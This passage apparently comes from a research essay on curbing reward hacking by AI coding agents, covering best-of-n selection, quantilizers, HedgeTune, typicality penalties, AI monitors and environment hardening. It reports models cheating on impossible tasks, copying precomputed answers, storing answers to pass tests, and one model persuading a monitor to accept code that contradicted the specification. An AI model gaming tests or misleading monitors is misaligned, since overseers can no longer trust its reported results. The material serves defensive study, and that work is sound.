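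Hiding the tests suits a quantilizer because the scorer can run them after the weak model has written its candidates. The weak model loses the chance to revise its work, but drawing many candidates partly makes up for this. Hidden tests don't help with programs that pass by mistake.

Hidden tests may also lead agents to take other shortcuts. Thaman ran chains of up to seven dependent steps, and exploit rates rose sharply at five steps, the first length to include a step that the agent couldn't check. Thaman suggests that agents have more reason to take shortcuts when they can't verify their work. Zhong and colleagues counted only cheating that passed the tests, while Thaman's rules flag suspicious actions in the logs, so hidden tests could reduce successful cheating without reducing attempts.

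#### An option to stop

Zhong and colleagues also let models end a run by asking for human intervention when they found an error in the task. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly.

Selection can undo this gain. Suppose a model cheats in 9% of its attempts at an impossible task and asks for help in the rest. If the scorer treats a request for help as a failed test, best-of-10 returns a cheating attempt 61% of the time. The company should count the requests for help before ranking the candidates, and give the task to a person if, say, three of the ten candidates ask for help.

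None of these results comes from a weak model on tasks too hard for it. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, perhaps because models need longer to understand a hard task well enough to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work fails at every level of difficulty, so a harder task gives a model no extra reason to cheat. This may be why the finding seems to contradict Thaman's results on harder variants.

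### Choosing how strictly to select

A company can also leave the weak model alone and improve the selection. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how true quality changes as selection becomes stricter. They define inference-time reward hacking as a decline in true quality while the score keeps rising, and the hacking threshold as the point where that decline starts.

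For best-of-n, average true quality provably has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The delivery-date function from the start is a case of rising and then falling. Best-of-n returns a correct repair if no draw is an exploit and at least one is correct. With 1% exploits, 30% correct repairs and 69% failures, the chance of this is:

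0.99^n − 0.69^n

The chance of choosing a good action is 30% with one draw, peaks at 88% with ten and falls to 37% with a hundred, so the hacking threshold is ten draws. The table repeats this calculation for other bases, again assuming that the scorer ranks exploits highest.

| Success rate s | Exploit rate e | Best n | Success at best n | Exploits at best n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 10 | 88% | 10% |
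| 30% | 0.1% | 16 | 98% | 2% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 151 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 549 | 39% | 42% |

In the last row, even the best n produces more exploits than successes. Tuning n keeps a company from selecting too strictly, but it can't fix a bad ratio of exploits to successes. The best n for success may also carry more risk than the company accepts, as in the third row if its limit is 5%.

To find the threshold in practice, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. Someone first collects a sample of outputs and gives each a true quality rating, for example from a stronger and more expensive model. HedgeTune converts the ordinary scores to percentiles, written as u from 0 to 1, and estimates the average true quality r(u) at each percentile. It then solves for the n at which one more draw would neither help nor hurt:

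∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

The same method can tune soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the researchers made the score misleading for only the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more draws, true quality was about 10% higher under tuned soft best-of-n than under ordinary best-of-n.

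They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which they used as the measure of true quality. Where reward hacking appeared, tuning kept quality near its peak. When higher scores from a small model consistently went with lower true quality, the best choice was not to select at all.

The calibration can miss rare exploits. If a severe exploit occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. HedgeTune could then recommend an n in the hundreds, even though the bound e/q would still show the risk.

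### The limit set by coverage

No selection rule can fully make up for a base that rarely succeeds and a scorer that makes mistakes. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure how well a base covers a target distribution of good outputs. They divide each output's probability under the target by its probability under the base, then average this ratio over outputs drawn from the target. A high average, C, means poor coverage. If the base succeeds with probability s and the target is the base's own distribution restricted to its successes, each success is 1/s times as likely under the target as under the base, so C = 1/s.

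They prove that, for any selection method, there are cases where the average true quality falls short of the target's by at least:

¼ × √(C × ε²)

Here ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the base's outputs, and C must be at least 16. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to successes and exploits and 0 to everything else. It is then wrong only about exploits, so ε² = e, and the shortfall becomes ¼ × √(e/s). This more general limit therefore also depends on e/s, the number of exploits per success, which determined the exploit share earlier. For the model with s = 0.2% and e = 0.1%, the shortfall is about 18 percentage points. A method may do better with a particular scorer that has the same error, but no method can guarantee a smaller shortfall from the size of the error alone, however many candidates it draws.

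Best-of-n can fall further short because increasing n makes the candidates more likely to include a good one but also turns up more of the scorer's mistakes. Huang and colleagues separate these effects with a rule that excludes outputs below a cut-off score and makes those above it more likely in proportion to how far they exceed it. A quantilizer also has a cut-off but raises the probability of every output above it by the same factor. Under both rules, a setting other than the number of draws limits how much more likely an output can become, so drawing more candidates doesn't weaken the guarantee.

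The quality of the scorer mattered more than the selection rule in experiments where Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answered school mathematics problems. With the smallest of four reward models as the scorer, taking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was about 6% less accurate than taking one answer at random, while the new rule left accuracy about the same. With the largest reward model, both rules raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. Many of the differences between the two rules weren't statistically significant.

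Sriraman and Block argue for a penalty that applies only when selection makes an output more than M times as likely as it is under the base. A quantilizer with q = 1/M never incurs this penalty. They prove that best-of-n with a suitable penalty of this kind keeps its win rate however many candidates it draws. This gives the weak-model proposal some support from a separate line of research, since capping how much selection can raise an output's probability protects quality as well as limiting exploits.

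### Penalizing untypical outputs

*From Curiosity to Caution* introduces a method, called caution, that lowers the scores of unusual responses, where reward models are least accurate. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's ordinary responses. The network tends to predict these features badly on an unusual response, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the response's score.

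They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the small network only on responses to school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The table shows accuracy when the system chose among 512 candidates.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

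The paper's headline gain of 15.5% on GSM8K compares the penalty's best result, at any number of candidates, to the reward model's result at 512. With 512 candidates for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model, because the reward model's scores made the selections worse overall.

Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave a higher score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it. Looking typical of the base's output is a good sign when the base often succeeds. But if the base solves a problem only once in 500 attempts, a correct solution may look as unusual as an exploit, and the penalty could remove both. The penalty may also miss common exploits that look like ordinary work, such as a simple table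 of stored answers.

An AI monitor could also discard suspicious candidates before selection. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks. If it caught the same share of a weak model's exploits and never discarded honest work, the 10% ceiling on success would rise to between 23% and 29%. The exploits it missed would be the more convincing ones. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the specification but matched the faulty test, and the monitor accepted the model's explanation that this kept the software compatible with older settings.

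### Hardening the environment

Thaman tested four ways to make loopholes harder to exploit:

- removing files the agent doesn't need, such as precomputed answers
- changing file names, or adding a random code that has to carry through the agent's work
- running the grader outside the agent's environment, with protected files and strict checks on the format of answers
- checking intermediate results by recomputing them

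Together, they reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. The share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, falling from 83.2% to 82.8%. o3 had copied the precomputed answers in the log task, but it solved the problem honestly once the folder was gone.

| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Changed names or random codes only | 5.2% |
| Recomputed steps only | 4.4% |
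| Fewer files only | 4.1% |
| Protected grader only | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each measure had removed the same fraction of exploits regardless of the others, all four together would have left 1.3%. The observed figure was lower, which suggests that the measures close different loopholes, and that an agent blocked from one loophole often uses another.

The 6.5% starting point is higher than the 4.6% simple average of the 13 models' rates on standard tasks, so it probably includes other runs, such as the chained tasks. Thaman also cautions that hardening works against the exploits seen so far. More capable models may find subtler ones, and neither figure includes exploits that the detection rules miss.

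### Hardening compared with a weak base

Replacing DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3 lowers the exploit rate on standard tasks by more than hardening the environment probably would. If hardening worked as well for R1-Zero as it did on average, it would lower its exploit rate from 13.9% to 1.7%, still nearly three times V3's 0.6% without hardening. But replacing the model also lowers the success rate by 3.4 points even on these fairly easy tasks, and by more if the competence gap is larger. Hardening lowers the success rate by almost nothing. A company that already has a strong, well-behaved model should therefore harden its environment before considering a weaker model.

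The two approaches also combine well. If hardening had its average effect, V3's exploit rate would fall to about 0.07%, and the bound at q = 0.1 would fall from 6% to 0.7%. V3's main exploit was reading leaked information, which removing unnecessary files prevents. Confirming a rate of 0.07% would take about 4,000 clean samples, far more than Thaman collected for any model.

Hardening may help more with a weak model than with a strong one, because it makes exploits require more skill. Suppose it turns a one-step exploit into a three-step one. With the per-step success rates from the break-in example, the strong model would then succeed a quarter as often as before, and the weak model one twenty-fifth as often. Thaman's results can't confirm this because they are averaged over all models.

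Neither approach fixes a scorer that rejects correct work. In the delivery-date example, correcting the faulty leap-year test would let the 300 correct repairs pass all twelve tests, tying them with the ten exploits that store the answers. A random choice among these 310 would return an exploit 3.2% of the time. Adding a test on a date the agent has never seen would make every correct repair score higher than all ten exploits. The company could then choose the top-scoring repair and avoid those exploits, even though e is still 1%.
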